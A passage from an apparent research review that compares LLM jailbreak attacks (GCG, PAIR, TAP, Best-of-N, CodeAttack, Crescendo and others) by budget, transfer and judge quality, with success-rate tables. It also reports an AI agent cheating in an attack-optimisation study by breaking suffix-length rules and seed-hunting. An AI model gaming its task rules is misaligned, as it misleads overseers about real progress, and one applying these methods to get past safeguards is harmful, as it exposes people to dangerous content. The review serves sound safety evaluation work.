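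Andriushchenko and colleagues could not run a direct search on Claude models because they had no access to token probabilities, but Anthropic's service let users write the beginning of the model's answer. Using this feature with the template, they reached a 100% success rate on every Claude model they tried, from Claude 2.0 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although about a fifth of the successes on Claude 2.1 were judging errors. The feature let them start the answer with agreement, the same result that GCG uses 256,000 evaluations to search for.

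These results show what a search adds to a template, but the main experiments don't test a search without a template. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2024) gives some idea of what the template adds. On ten open models, the template with random search had an average success rate of 89%, compared with 28% for GCG and 13% for PAIR. The paper concludes that discrete optimisation (a search over tokens) clearly beats attacks written by language models, but most of that lead belongs to the attack that includes a hand-written template. GCG, which has no template, was only 15 points ahead of PAIR.

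The missing gradient is unlikely to explain why the combined attack did better than GCG. According to *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (2026), a random search with neither gradients nor a hand-written starting point can match or exceed gradient methods. If so, gradients are helpful but not essential to a search, which needs a score that can improve in small steps and enough attempts to find those improvements.

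### How well gradient attacks hold up

The early success rates for GCG partly reflect lenient judging by phrase matching. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) lists the 29 phrases that researchers used, mostly apologies and standard refusals. An answer counted as a success if it contained none of these phrases, so the test accepted nonsense and rejected detailed harmful answers that contained the word "illegal". When Chao and colleagues compared this test with human labels on 100 answers, it counted 23% of the harmless answers as successes and missed 16% of the harmful ones.

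The phrase test suits GCG especially poorly because it measures almost the same thing that GCG optimises. GCG searches for text that makes a model replace its refusal with an agreeing phrase, and the test checks whether the refusal is gone. A model that agrees and then writes something useless satisfies both. In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) scored the same attacks first with the phrase test and then by having GPT-4o judge whether the answers were harmful. The success rate was 93.3% with the phrase test and 62.6% with GPT-4o on a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, and 68.7% and 39.9% respectively on a Llama model with one billion.

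Published success rates for GCG on Llama 2 7B, with a separate suffix for each request, range from 2% in the PAIR experiments to 56% in the original GCG paper, with 36% in the experiments of Boreiko and colleagues. The studies also used different requests and system prompts (the developer's standing instructions to the model), so the variation can't be attributed to the judge alone. Any one of these rates is a poor guide to how well the attack works.

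#### Larger models

Tan and colleagues also attacked gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters, and succeeded on only 4.0% of requests, as judged by GPT-4o. The rate was 12.3% on requests for harmful code. They concluded that GCG works less well on larger models, possibly because the loss is harder to minimise.

Three models aren't enough to establish this, especially since they come from three different companies and the largest is also a reasoning model, which writes out its thoughts before it answers. The attack also had a small budget of 200 steps with 100 candidates each, or 20,000 evaluations, about 8% of the original setting. With so much less computing power, a harder search would probably fail more often, whatever made it harder.

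Xiu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack*, found no such limit. They tested a gradient attack on 40 open models from 12 families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and report success on all 100 requests for every model. The attack samples answers from the model and targets a harmful one, rather than a fixed agreeing sentence. It repeats this as the suffix changes, and lengthens the suffix when the search gets stuck. On four of the models, the best earlier gradient attacks averaged 53.2% success.

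The perfect score may overstate the attack's success, because Xiu and colleagues judged success with nearly the same criteria that the attack uses to choose its targets. An attack that exploited the scorer's mistakes would look just as successful. Even so, the result makes it hard to argue that size alone protects a model of up to 32 billion parameters from someone who has its weights. Neither study gives much evidence about the far larger models that companies keep closed.

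#### Transfer to other models

Attackers can't run GCG on a closed model, so the attack threatens closed models only if suffixes found on open models also work on them. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, tested this kind of transfer on 13 open models, measuring how much a suffix raised the success rate above that of the plain request. Suffixes optimised on the combinations of models that Zou and colleagues had used barely raised the success rate on the six models whose safety training used comparisons between answers. Suffixes didn't even transfer between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2. Models that had learned to refuse only by imitating example answers were much easier to break.

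Meade and colleagues repeated part of the original transfer experiment with its original test and got similar numbers. Their broader results differed because they tested a wider selection of models, whereas Zou and colleagues had mostly tested open models with weaker safety training. In the PAIR experiments, transfer also varied among closed models. Suffixes found on Vicuna worked on 57% of requests to GPT-3.5, but on only 4% of requests to a later version of GPT-4 and to Gemini Pro, and on none to Claude.

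Meade and colleagues describe the better-trained models as extremely hard to jailbreak, even with a suffix optimised on the model itself. On Llama 2 13B, such suffixes raised the attack success rate by an average of only four percentage points. But this finding is about GCG, and the template with random search succeeded on every request against the same model.

*Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* claims instead that GCG suffixes are inherently universal and transferable, even when the search uses one model and one request. Both findings could hold if only a few suffixes transfer well. An attacker who can easily produce many suffixes needs only a few that transfer, so the average over three suffixes that Meade and colleagues report may understate the danger.

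In *Guiding not Forcing*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) traced much of the poor transfer to GCG's loss, which targets one exact opening even though a jailbroken model will often phrase its answer differently. Much of the search therefore goes into forcing one wording on one model, which doesn't help the attack work on others. Yang and colleagues instead told the model in the prompt how to begin its answer, and scored only the first few tokens of that opening. Average success on seven other models rose from 18.4% to 50.3%, and success on the Llama 3 model used for the search rose from 31.5% to 85.2%. GPT-4 remained difficult to attack, with success rising from 5.8% to 13.5%.

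Nearly all of the gain in transfer came from the first change, which added a plain instruction about how to begin the response. That change alone raised the average to 44.8%, while shortening the scored text alone lowered it to 14.1%. The instruction is a form of refusal suppression, which people had used before GCG existed.

#### Unreadable text

GCG suffixes usually look like gibberish, which a filter can detect. Boreiko and colleagues built one that measures how unusual each pair of neighbouring tokens is, based on a trillion tokens of real text. It lets through 99.9% of ordinary text and stops most unmodified suffixes. When they restricted the attacks' search to text that would pass the filter, average success fell from 89% to 82% for the template with random search and from 28% to 24% for GCG.

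Unreadable text is therefore mostly a by-product of searching without a readability constraint. The token pairs in the successful attacks were still uncommon, and some were typical of Reddit posts or computer code. A filter of this kind makes attacks harder but doesn't remove the weakness.

### Attack algorithms written by AI agents

By 2026, more than 30 published methods had built on GCG or competed with it. *Claudini* (2026) tested whether an AI agent could improve on all of them. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and had the code and results of 33 existing methods. In each of about 100 rounds, it wrote a new search algorithm, ran it within a fixed computing budget and looked at the loss before trying again.

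The target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open OpenAI model that checks whether a message breaks a given policy. An attack succeeded if the model labelled a harmful request as safe. This is only part of a jailbreak, since the attacker would still need another model to answer the request. The agent's best algorithm succeeded 80% of the time on 40 requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, compared with 48% for the best existing method. The agent had not used any of these requests in development.

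That is 32 out of 40 requests, compared with 19. The 80% is probably a little high, because the researchers picked the algorithm with the best test result from a run of 100. But a second, independent run reached 75%, and a gap this wide is hard to explain by selection.

The older methods reached a lower loss than the agent's on the request used for development but did worse on new requests, which means they had fitted that one request too closely. Zou and colleagues saw the same pattern in 2023, when longer searches made suffixes less effective against other models.

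Another experiment compared the agent with an automatic tuning program, which tried 100 settings for each of 25 published methods. The algorithms had to make open models produce random strings of tokens, so knowing about jailbreaks gave no advantage. The agent's best algorithm reached a loss about ten times lower than the best tuned method, so the agent's advantage went beyond better settings. The same algorithm also worked on a task and a model the agent had never seen, a prompt injection attack on Meta-SecAlign-70B, which its developers had trained to resist such attacks. It succeeded on all 50 test cases, while the best tuned method reached 82%.

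#### How much of it was new

The gains came mostly from recombining known parts and tuning the result. The best algorithm from one of the two runs against the safeguard model merged two published methods. The best from the other combined a published method with iterated local search, a standard technique that makes a few random changes whenever the search gets stuck and continues from there. *Claudini* reports no fundamentally new algorithms, and the rare new ideas were mostly ways of getting unstuck.

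The agent depended heavily on existing methods. Its best loss on the random strings was 0.12 with the full library and 2.12 when the researchers gave it only GCG. Even then, it borrowed another published method it found online. For an agent running on GPT-5.5, the loss rose from 1.06 with the library to 6.03 without it.

Some of the apparent progress came from cheating. In one run against the safeguard model, the agent ran out of real improvements and began using longer suffixes than the rules allowed, searching for lucky random seeds, and starting each attempt from its previous best answer. These tricks lowered the loss on the development request but didn't help on new requests.

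Optimisation research therefore shows its own reduction to a few patterns. *Claudini* sorts the 33 earlier methods into those that use gradients to swap tokens, those that first treat tokens as if they could vary continuously, and those that search without gradients. All of them try to force a chosen output, and better results have come mainly from recombining their parts. Ma and colleagues saw much the same when a coding agent rewrote published jailbreaks. In *AutoRISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026), all eight of an agent's new ways of building prompts also combined techniques it had started with.

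Two features of these experiments limit what we can conclude from this. All of the agents began with a library of human ideas and a score to improve, which rewards recombination. *Claudini* also had the agent run a complete attack to test each idea, which left little room to explore half-formed ones. The results show that recombination is enough to beat the best published methods, but not whether better ideas exist.

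The other reason is that a few algorithms can produce an unlimited number of attacks. A developer can't list the suffixes in advance, since a new search will usually end in a different string. Training against the search itself is more promising. Mazeika and colleagues trained a model called R2D2 against GCG, which then succeeded on only 6% of requests. Random search with the standard template succeeded on 12%. But Andriushchenko and colleagues reached 90% without any search, by switching to a template that contained a sample harmful answer for the model to imitate.

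## Which attacks succeed more often under the same budget?

Published success rates for PAIR, TAP and GCG are a poor guide to which attack is better, because the experiments allowed anything from a few dozen attempts to hundreds of thousands. When several teams gave competing attacks equal budgets in 2026, the best simple attacks beat most of the elaborate ones on older and open models but fell well behind on newer models.

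### Eleven attacks with 100 calls each

*Fair ASR*, from August 2026, is the broadest of these comparisons. It tested 11 black-box attacks on 200 HarmBench requests against five models: two sizes of Llama 3.1, two sizes of gpt-oss, and GPT-4o. Each attack could call the target at most 100 times per request and stopped at its first success. Calls that were refused or used only for warm-up counted toward the limit.

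| Attack | Kind | Average success | Range over the five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | LLM-driven | 98.7% | 97.0–99.5% |
| CodeAttack | 8 templates | 90.7% | 83.5–96.0% |
| CipherChat | 5 encodings | 88.5% | 76.5–96.0% |
| Best-of-N | Random variants | 81.3% | 54.5–96.0% |
| TAP | LLM-driven | 70.3% | 22.5–94.5% |
| Rainbow Teaming | LLM-driven | 65.9% | 0.0–98.0% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | LLM-driven | 61.7% | 16.0–92.0% |
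| PAIR | LLM-driven | 60.8% | 30.5–79.5% |
| GPTFuzzer | LLM-driven | 43.7% | 15.0–82.5% |
| AutoDAN | LLM-driven | 27.7% | 11.0–37.5% |
| DeepInception | 8 templates | 24.1% | 0.0–56.5% |

CodeAttack presents the request as a programming task. It reached 90.7% with at most eight calls, because He and colleagues sent each of its eight templates once. On Llama 3.1 8B, one template alone succeeded on 62% of requests, more than PAIR or Best-of-N managed within ten calls. But DeepInception, which also has eight templates, built around nested stories, came last. Template attacks stop once every template has been sent, whereas the other attacks can use all 100 calls.

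ReNeLLM succeeded more often than any other attack. It uses a helper model to reword the request, then nests the result in another task. The two most successful attacks therefore both rely on nesting, one of the common families of human-written jailbreaks. ReNeLLM needs fewer target calls because it makes more helper calls. In a test on Llama 3.1 8B, it reached 60% success with a limit of one target call per request and an average of 17.5 helper calls. To reach the same rate, PAIR needed a limit of 13 target calls and averaged 7.1 helper calls.

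Some of the LLM-driven attacks might have done better with a different helper model. All of them used one with seven billion parameters. When He and colleagues replaced it with another of the same size, AutoDAN's average success rate rose from 27.7% to 49.0%, while the other attacks changed by at most about five points. A much stronger helper could make a larger difference. *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* studied more than 500 attacker-target pairs and found that more capable models are better attackers, and that success drops sharply once the target is more capable than the attacker.

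PAIR also ran as one chain of up to 100 revisions instead of the usual 30 fresh starts. If PAIR's success comes mostly from fresh starts, its 60.8% success rate understates what it can do with 100 calls.

The judge, LlamaGuard4, is also a concern because it is a classifier that developers normally use to block harmful text. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) rejected such classifiers as judges in *Depth, Not Breadth* because they can mark an answer as harmful when it only repeats a harmful request in code. On code-based attacks, their preferred judge and the classifier differed by up to 40 points, in both directions. The choice of judge could therefore have distorted CodeAttack's score in particular, but it explains little of the attack's high success rate on the two gpt-oss models. When He and colleagues ran the eight templates on 100 JailbreakBench requests with GPT-4o as a stricter judge,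 success on those models was 86% and 76%, compared with 89% and 82% under LlamaGuard4.

### Why the ranking depends on the number of calls

With a limit of five calls on Llama 3.1 8B, TAP succeeded on 60.5% of requests and Best-of-N on 43.5%. With a limit of 100, Best-of-N led by 96.0% to 91.5%. The same reversal appears in the averages over all five models on JailbreakBench:

| Calls allowed | ReNeLLM | TAP | Best-of-N | PAIR |
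|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.4% | 16.4% | 9.2% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 83.8% | 36.4% | 27.2% | 29.8% |
| 10 | 92.4% | 45.2% | 38.4% | 36.8% |
| 30 | 97.8% | 59.6% | 59.6% | 43.0% |
| 50 | 98.4% | 65.4% | 68.8% | 47.8% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 71.6% | 78.6% | 54.4% |

TAP's evaluator discards weak prompts before they use up a call, so its first few calls are more likely to succeed than random ones. Any attack that starts ahead will lose some of its lead, because it has fewer requests left to break and those are harder. This explains why Best-of-N caught up, but not why it overtook TAP. A likely reason is that TAP builds each round on the previous round's best-scoring prompts, so its later prompts resemble its earlier ones, while Best-of-N keeps making unrelated changes. He and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

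The final lead on Llama 3.1 8B is only nine requests out of 200, which could be chance. The averages are more reliable, but they hide large differences between models. After 100 calls on the HarmBench requests, TAP still led on GPT-4o by 85.0% to 54.5%, while Best-of-N led on gpt-oss-120b by 71.0% to 22.5%. He and colleagues suggest that the gpt-oss models refuse in such uniform language that an attack which relies on the answers can learn little from them. Uniform refusals would not hinder Best-of-N, which ignores the answers.

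### How repeated tries add up

Best-of-N gains from a large budget because small chances accumulate. If every call has a 2% chance of success on every request, the expected success rate after 100 calls is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

Now suppose that half the requests have a 4% chance per call and the other half have none. The average chance per call is still 2%, but the success rate after 100 calls is

½ × (1 − 0.96¹⁰⁰) ≈ 49%,

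and no number of further calls could take it past 50%. Predicting the result of many tries therefore requires knowing how much the requests differ in difficulty, as well as the success rate of a single try.

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, introduced the attack, which repeats a request with random changes to its spelling and capitalization, and ran it for up to 10,000 tries per request. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a harmful answer to 0.6% of requests when asked once without these changes. The attack raised that rate to 41% within 100 tries and 78% within 10,000. On GPT-4o, 100 tries per request reached 50% and cost $9.

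With 500 tries on three models, Best-of-N succeeded between 3.5 and 22 times as often as sending the unaltered request repeatedly. Its changes to the request made a harmful answer more likely, but success still depended heavily on chance, since a prompt that had worked once worked again only about 20% of the time.

Hughes and colleagues found that success grew roughly according to a power law,

−log(ASR) = aN^(−b),

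where N is the number of tries and a and b are constants for each model. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the two rates above imply that each tenfold increase in tries cuts −log(ASR) roughly in half. By that formula, the success rate would be about 63% after 1,000 tries and 88% after 100,000. The researchers fitted the law to the first 1,000 tries and predicted the rate at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. Their forecasts were consistently too low for the models that turned out easiest to break.

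#### A model of easy and hard requests

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, offers an explanation that would account for those low forecasts. It adapts a model from physics in which particles escape from traps by chance. The probability that one answer to one variant of a request is harmful is

p = e^(−α − η/T).

Here α is a barrier that is the same for every variant of a request, and η is a second barrier that differs between random variants. T is the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are. Five numbers describe a target model: the average and spread of α across requests, the average and spread of a quantity that sets how large η tends to be, and the correlation between α and that quantity.

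If the attacker samples one answer per variant, only the average of p over all variants of a request matters. In Biroli's fit for Qwen2.5 7B, this average is about 1.2% for a typical request, so the attack takes about 80 tries. A request one standard deviation harder takes about 470 tries, and one two standard deviations harder takes about 2,750. Attacks on the easy requests succeed early, and after that the success rate depends almost entirely on the hard ones.

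On this account, no single power law fits the whole curve, because the exponent keeps rising with the number of tries. A law fitted to a small budget will predict too many attack failures at a large one, which is the error Hughes and colleagues saw. On two Qwen models, Biroli's version fitted to 100 variants predicted the share of unbroken requests at up to 10,000 variants better than a power law did. But the fit used 300 answers to each of the 100 variants, three times as many answers in total as the run it predicted. The result is good evidence about the shape of the curve, but developers can't yet use it to estimate quickly what a patient attacker could do. Most of the experiments added noise to the model's internal representation of the text, which an outside attacker can't do, although a check with ordinary character changes supported the same form.

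Best-of-N may improve much faster when the attacker combines it with another attack. Hughes and colleagues put a long series of sample exchanges before each request to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which cut the number of tries needed for a 74% success rate from 6,000 to 274. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, 2026) reports that adding an adversarial prompt can turn slow polynomial growth in success into exponential growth. Biroli argues that a small test set would also make the growth look exponential, because once only the hardest request remains, the failure rate falls exponentially whether or not the attack has changed.

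#### False successes add up too

A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers at random will report a false success on about 8% of requests within eight tries, and on 63% within 100. Hughes and colleagues guarded against this by reading every flagged answer themselves, but He and colleagues relied on an automated judge. In Biroli's experiments, a blind human audit agreed with 79% of one judge's flags but only 14% of another's. The judge that He and colleagues used had up to 100 chances per request to record a false success for Best-of-N and at most eight for CodeAttack, so Best-of-N's 81.3% is the less certain of the two figures.

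### Different ways of using the same 100 tries

Best-of-N usually varies only the surface of a request, for example by randomly changing characters. Zhang, Liu and colleagues compared this with putting the request into code, and gave each attack 100 tries per request. The two looked similar on Llama 3.1 8B without a defence, where random character changes succeeded on 89 of 100 requests and the code version succeeded on 95.

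The researchers then added SAGE, a defence that instructs the model to assess each request before answering it. With this defence, character changes succeeded on three requests and the code version on 67. The gap was smaller on two other models, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, where the code version succeeded on 22 and 15 requests and character changes on none.

The code prompt stayed the same on every try, while the character changes were new each time, so the two attacks differ in more than their encoding. Zhang, Liu and colleagues therefore tested other combinations on the Llama model, including some against LlamaGuard-3, a separate classifier that screens each prompt. The table shows how many of 100 requests each attack succeeded on.

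| What the attacker sends 100 times | No defence | SAGE | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plain request, unchanged | 52 | 7 | 5 |
| The request with new character changes each time | 89 | 3 | 16 |
| The request in new words each time | 69 | not tested | 52 |
| The request in code, unchanged | 95 | 67 | 13 |
| The request in new words and in code | 99 | 74 | 57 |

Encoding requests as code helped most against SAGE, while rewording them helped most against the classifier. Against SAGE, switching from the plain request to code raised the number of successes from 7 to 67, and also rewording the request added only seven more, which could be chance. Against the classifier, rewording the code version raised successes from 13 to 57, while adding code to requests that were already reworded raised them only from 52 to 57.

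This happens because the defences assess prompts differently. The classifier gives an identical prompt the same verdict every time, so an attacker has to change the prompt to get another chance. Under SAGE, the target model writes its assessment and answer together, with some randomness, so a prompt that fails once may pass later. When the researchers removed the randomness, in a separate run with a corrected version of the code prompt, the number of broken requests under SAGE fell from 59 to 16. Without a defence, it fell only from 96 to 83.

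The experiment also shows that some requests can be much harder to break than others. Under SAGE, a single try of the code version succeeded 1.77% of the time on Qwen2.5 7B. If every request had the same chance, 100 tries would have broken about 83% of them. The actual figure was 22%, so most requests must have had a far lower chance than the average.

*Depth, Not Breadth* reports as its main result that a combined attack is 9 to 68 times as successful as its two ingredients added together. That figure is generous because the code prompt gets one try as an ingredient but 100 as part of the combination. A fairer comparison gives the plain request and the code version 100 tries each, and the difference is still very large, at 7 against 67. However, this result comes from a single model with eight billion parameters, and the 67 falls to 24 on a stricter count of answers with usable detail.

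The first row shows that repetition alone can account for part of Best-of-N's success. With no defence, sending each request 100 times without altering it succeeded on 52 of the 100 requests against Llama 3.1 8B. He et al. did not test this baseline, and repetition would have gained almost nothing in their experiment because they turned off the target model's randomness. Real attackers often face models whose answers vary, so resending the same request can help them.

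### Newer models

He and colleagues also tested a few of the attacks on GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a limit of 20 calls per request. GPT-4o was the judge, and only its top score counted as a success. They added their own attack, ReCode, in which a helper model rewrites the request in less alarming terms, then a program makes random character changes and nests the result in code.

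| Attack | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeAttack (8 templates) | 33% | 11% | 11% |
| Best-of-N | 7% | 2% | 12% |
| TAP | 50% | 12% | 43% |
| ReNeLLM | 31% | 54% | 21% |
| ReCode | 85% | 80% | 46% |
| ReCode without the code | 49% | 70% | 57% |

The simple attacks lost most of their success. A limit of 20 calls hurts Best-of-N, which needs many tries, but it can't have hurt CodeAttack, which never uses more than eight. CodeAttack's success rate still fell to between 11% and 33%. The fall must come mainly from the newer models and the safeguards around them, because CodeAttack kept its high rates on the gpt-oss models under the same judge. Developers have had since 2024 to train against its published templates.

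ReCode did far better using familiar techniques. Without the rewriting step, and with a fixed set of code templates, its success rate fell to 5%, 12% and 4%, so the code and character changes achieved little by themselves. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, adding code made the attack easier to block, as the service's content filter stopped 40.4% of calls with code and 15.1% without it. A simple pattern can help on one model and make the attack easier to detect on another, so a ranking from one set of models may not hold for another set.

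A later study, *Diagnose Before You Refine* (Tan, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), covers newer targets but leaves out simple attacks and gradient attacks. It compared four LLM-driven attacks with ten calls per request. TAP succeeded more often than PAIR on all three closed models, by 62% to 22% on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 67% to 39% on GPT-4.1 mini, and 15% to 2% on Claude Haiku 5.5. The paper's own attack, which uses more detailed feedback on each answer, beat TAP by 4 to 11 percentage points. The target mattered more than the choice between TAP and the new attack, since even the better of the two succeeded on only 19% of requests against Claude Haiku 5.5.

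### Attacks over several messages

He and colleagues tested only attacks that send a single message at a time. In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) similarly compared five attacks that lead the target through a conversation. One of these, Crescendo, follows a fixed strategy of small steps and writes each message in response to the target's last answer. Another, X-Teaming, draws up several plans of attack and can restart with a new plan when one fails.

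The researchers first ran each attack as its original paper described, with up to 50 exchanges and the attack's own judge. They then reran each attack with at most ten exchanges, three retries per message and no restarts, and counted an answer as a success only if three judges agreed. The table shows both sets of results on 159 HarmBench requests.

| Attack | GPT-4o, original settings | GPT-4o, equal settings | GPT-5, original settings | GPT-5, equal settings |
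|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 44.7% | 81.1% | 11.3% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 59.8% | 56.6% | 25.2% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 86.8% | 17.6% | 71.1% | 7.6% |
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 67.3% | 24.1% | 18.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 19.5% | 35.2% | 10.7% |

Crescendo went from fourth place to first on GPT-4o, and from last to second on GPT-5. It also came first on both Llama 3 models in the study. Its own success rate changed little, and most of the reordering happened because the other attacks' success rates fell.

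The success rates of Foot-in-the-Door and ActorBreaker fell for different reasons. Foot-in-the-Door lost only 7.5 percentage points on GPT-4o when the budget shrank, but its rate dropped from 86.8% to 17.6% when all three judges had to agree. Its high published rates were due in large part to a lenient judge. ActorBreaker depended more on its budget. With the judge unchanged, the smaller budget cut its rate on GPT-4o from 64.8% to 30.8%.

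The same limits hurt some attacks more than others. X-Teaming and ActorBreaker rely on switching to a new plan after a failure, which the ban on restarts prevented. The comparison therefore shows which attack does best in one short conversation, and an attacker who can open a new chat after every refusal might still prefer X-Teaming. Even without restarts, X-Teaming beat Crescendo on GPT-5 by 25.2% to 18.3%, a difference of 11 requests. Crescendo led by similar margins on the other three models, so the two attacks are nearly tied and well ahead of the rest.

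Zhang, Wei and colleagues also tested whether X-Teaming needs its list of plans. They restarted Crescendo several times with the same strategy but more randomness in its wording, and gave both attacks the same rules for revising and retrying. Crescendo reached a high success rate within the first few runs, and X-Teaming caught up later. Random variation on one good strategy worked about as well as a set of deliberately different strategies. A combination of Crescendo's way of writing messages and X-Teaming's rules for revising and retrying beat both attacks on 19 of 21 models.

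Crescendo is the simpler of the two leading attacks, but it is more complex than a template because it needs a second language model to read each answer and write the next message.

### Equal computation

Counting target calls doesn't work for GCG, which makes most of its evaluations on the attacker's own copy of a model. Two studies from 2026 measured computation instead, so that gradient attacks could take part. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) compared GCG, PAIR and a set of eight templates by the number of arithmetic operations each one used. A model with N parameters needs about

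2 × N × L

operations to process L tokens. For a model with seven billion parameters, an answer of 250 tokens takes 3.5 trillion operations. One step of GCG, which in this study tried 128 suffixes in a text of about 100 tokens, takes about 180 trillion, or roughly 50 times as many.

The table shows how many trillions of operations per request each attack used, on average, to reach a 50% success rate on HarmBench.

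| Target | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 399.7 | 38.9 | 22.8 |
| Tulu 3 8B, fully trained | 503.6 | 72.4 | 25.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | not reached | 31.3 | 21.2 |

Templates needed the smallest budget to reach a 50% success rate on all nine models that the researchers attacked directly, but other attacks sometimes succeeded more often in the end. After ten steps on Qwen3 4B, PAIR had succeeded on 98% of requests, compared with 86% for the templates.

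Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that larger models are much better protected against GCG than against templates, because the compute for GCG rose 20-fold between the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models, while the compute for templates rose only 2.8-fold. Much of this difference comes from how compute is counted. The largest model is about 15 times the size of the smallest, so each GCG step takes about 15 times as much compute even if the search is no harder. The compute for a template attempt includes running a judge model whose size stays the same, so the total rises more slowly. The success rates are better evidence of resistance. With ten steps, GCG's success rate fell from 99% to 73%, while the templates' fell only from 99% to 94%.

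*Risk Under Pressure* fills only part of the gap that *Fair ASR* left. It runs GCG for ten steps with 128 candidates each, or 1,280 evaluations, which is half a percent of GCG's original budget. This shows that GCG is a poor choice for an attacker with little computing power, but not how a full GCG search compares with templates once those are exhausted. The paper also tests only models with eight billion parameters or fewer.

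*Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* (Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran, 2026) reached a similar conclusion with a wider range of attacks. It compared optimisation, refinement by a language model, repeated sampling and a genetic algorithm, and found that attacks that work by prompting tended to achieve the most for a given amount of computation.

An attacker who uses someone else's model may care less about operations than about tokens, which many services charge for. The best plan then changes again. In *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (2025), the attack surrounds the harmful request with a long context, and longer contexts leave room for fewer attempts. With a budget of 10,000 tokens, the best context length was 1,000 tokens, which allowed about ten attempts. With 50,000, it was 10,000 tokens, which allowed about five. Counting calls would make those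 five long prompts look like half the effort of the ten short ones, although they use five times as many tokens.

All these measures leave out the work that went into an attack before anyone used it. Boreiko and colleagues point out that an attacker who looks up a ready-made jailbreak appears to have used no computation, however long its author spent on it. The same applies to a universal suffix. Zou and colleagues' search could take up to 6.4 million evaluations, an average of 6,400 per request if the suffix is later used for 1,000 requests, and someone who copies the suffix doesn't have to run the search.

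## Are the answers that jailbreaks obtain any use to the attacker?

A model can stop refusing and still give an answer that is too vague or too wrong to use. If elaborate attacks make answers worse than simple attacks do, success rates will make the elaborate attacks look better than they are.

One published attack translated harmful requests into Scots Gaelic and reportedly succeeded 43% of the time on GPT-4. Bowen, Emmons and colleagues (2024), in *How to evaluate jailbreak methods*, tried it with a request about explosives. The answer began alarmingly but contained nothing a bomb-maker could use. It went on to advise the reader to make a plan, find materials, put them together and test the result.

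In *How Real is Your Jailbreak?*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) classified answers as refused, irrelevant, unhelpful, incorrect or successful. They found that a widely used GPT-4 judge overstated success by 27% on average. Most of the answers ReNeLLM obtained were unhelpful, meaning they touched on the topic but gave too little detail to act on. Such answers may therefore account for some of ReNeLLM's lead in the comparison by He and colleagues. Liu and colleagues tested older models, though, so the proportions could differ on newer ones.

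In *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026), changing only the judge model raised the success rate of one GCG variant from 6% to 88%.

### How StrongREJECT scores an answer

StrongREJECT is a benchmark from 2024 that measures how useful an answer is as well as whether the model refused. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, assembled 313 harmful requests with checkable answers. A language model grades each answer on whether it is a refusal, how specific it is and how convincing it is. The last two grades run from 1 to 5, and the benchmark rescales them to run from 0 to 1. The score is

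score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2,

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model doesn't refuse, and its answer gets 2 for being specific and 4 for being convincing. These become 0.25 and 0.75, so the score is 0.5. A refusal always scores 0.

To check the grader, Souly and colleagues paid people to label 1,361 answers. On average, phrase matching scored answers 0.48 higher than the human labels, while the StrongREJECT rubric scored them 0.01 higher. The HarmBench judge did about as well as the rubric on this measure.

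The team then tested 37 jailbreak methods on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 70B. According to Bowen and colleagues, many attacks with reported success rates near 100% scored below 0.2. PAIR and PAP scored highest on GPT-4o, and no other attack scored above 0.37 there. PAP uses a language model to rewrite the request with persuasion techniques.

Most of these methods scored low individually, but together they were very effective. An attacker who tried all 37 and kept the best answer to each request would have scored 0.95 on GPT-4o. The true figure is probably a little lower, because picking the highest of 37 grades favors answers that the grader scored too high by mistake.

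The simplest attack, repeating the plain request, also produces many empty answers. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 7B each of 50 requests 100 times. Every request eventually got an answer with no stock refusal phrase, but only half got one that passed a version of the StrongREJECT rubric.

Even a high score doesn't prove that an attacker gained much, because Souly and colleagues chose requests that anyone with internet access could answer within an hour. They did this so that publishing the answers would do no harm.

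#### Willing but less able

Souly and colleagues suspected that jailbreaks make models less able as well as more willing to answer. To separate the two effects, they tried the 37 methods where refusals weren't an issue, sending the harmful requests to Dolphin, a model whose developers had removed its safety training, and harmless exam questions to GPT-4o. In both experiments, the attacks that best prevented refusals in ordinary models tended to damage the answers most. GPT-4o normally got 75% of the exam questions right, but it got fewer than 15% right when they were written in Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits.

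The loss of ability is clear, but its link with willingness may be partly an artefact of how Souly and colleagues measured willingness. They used phrase matching, which counts nonsense as a willing answer.

### The jailbreak tax

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, defined the loss of ability as a share of what the model can normally do:

jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy under the jailbreak) / normal accuracy.

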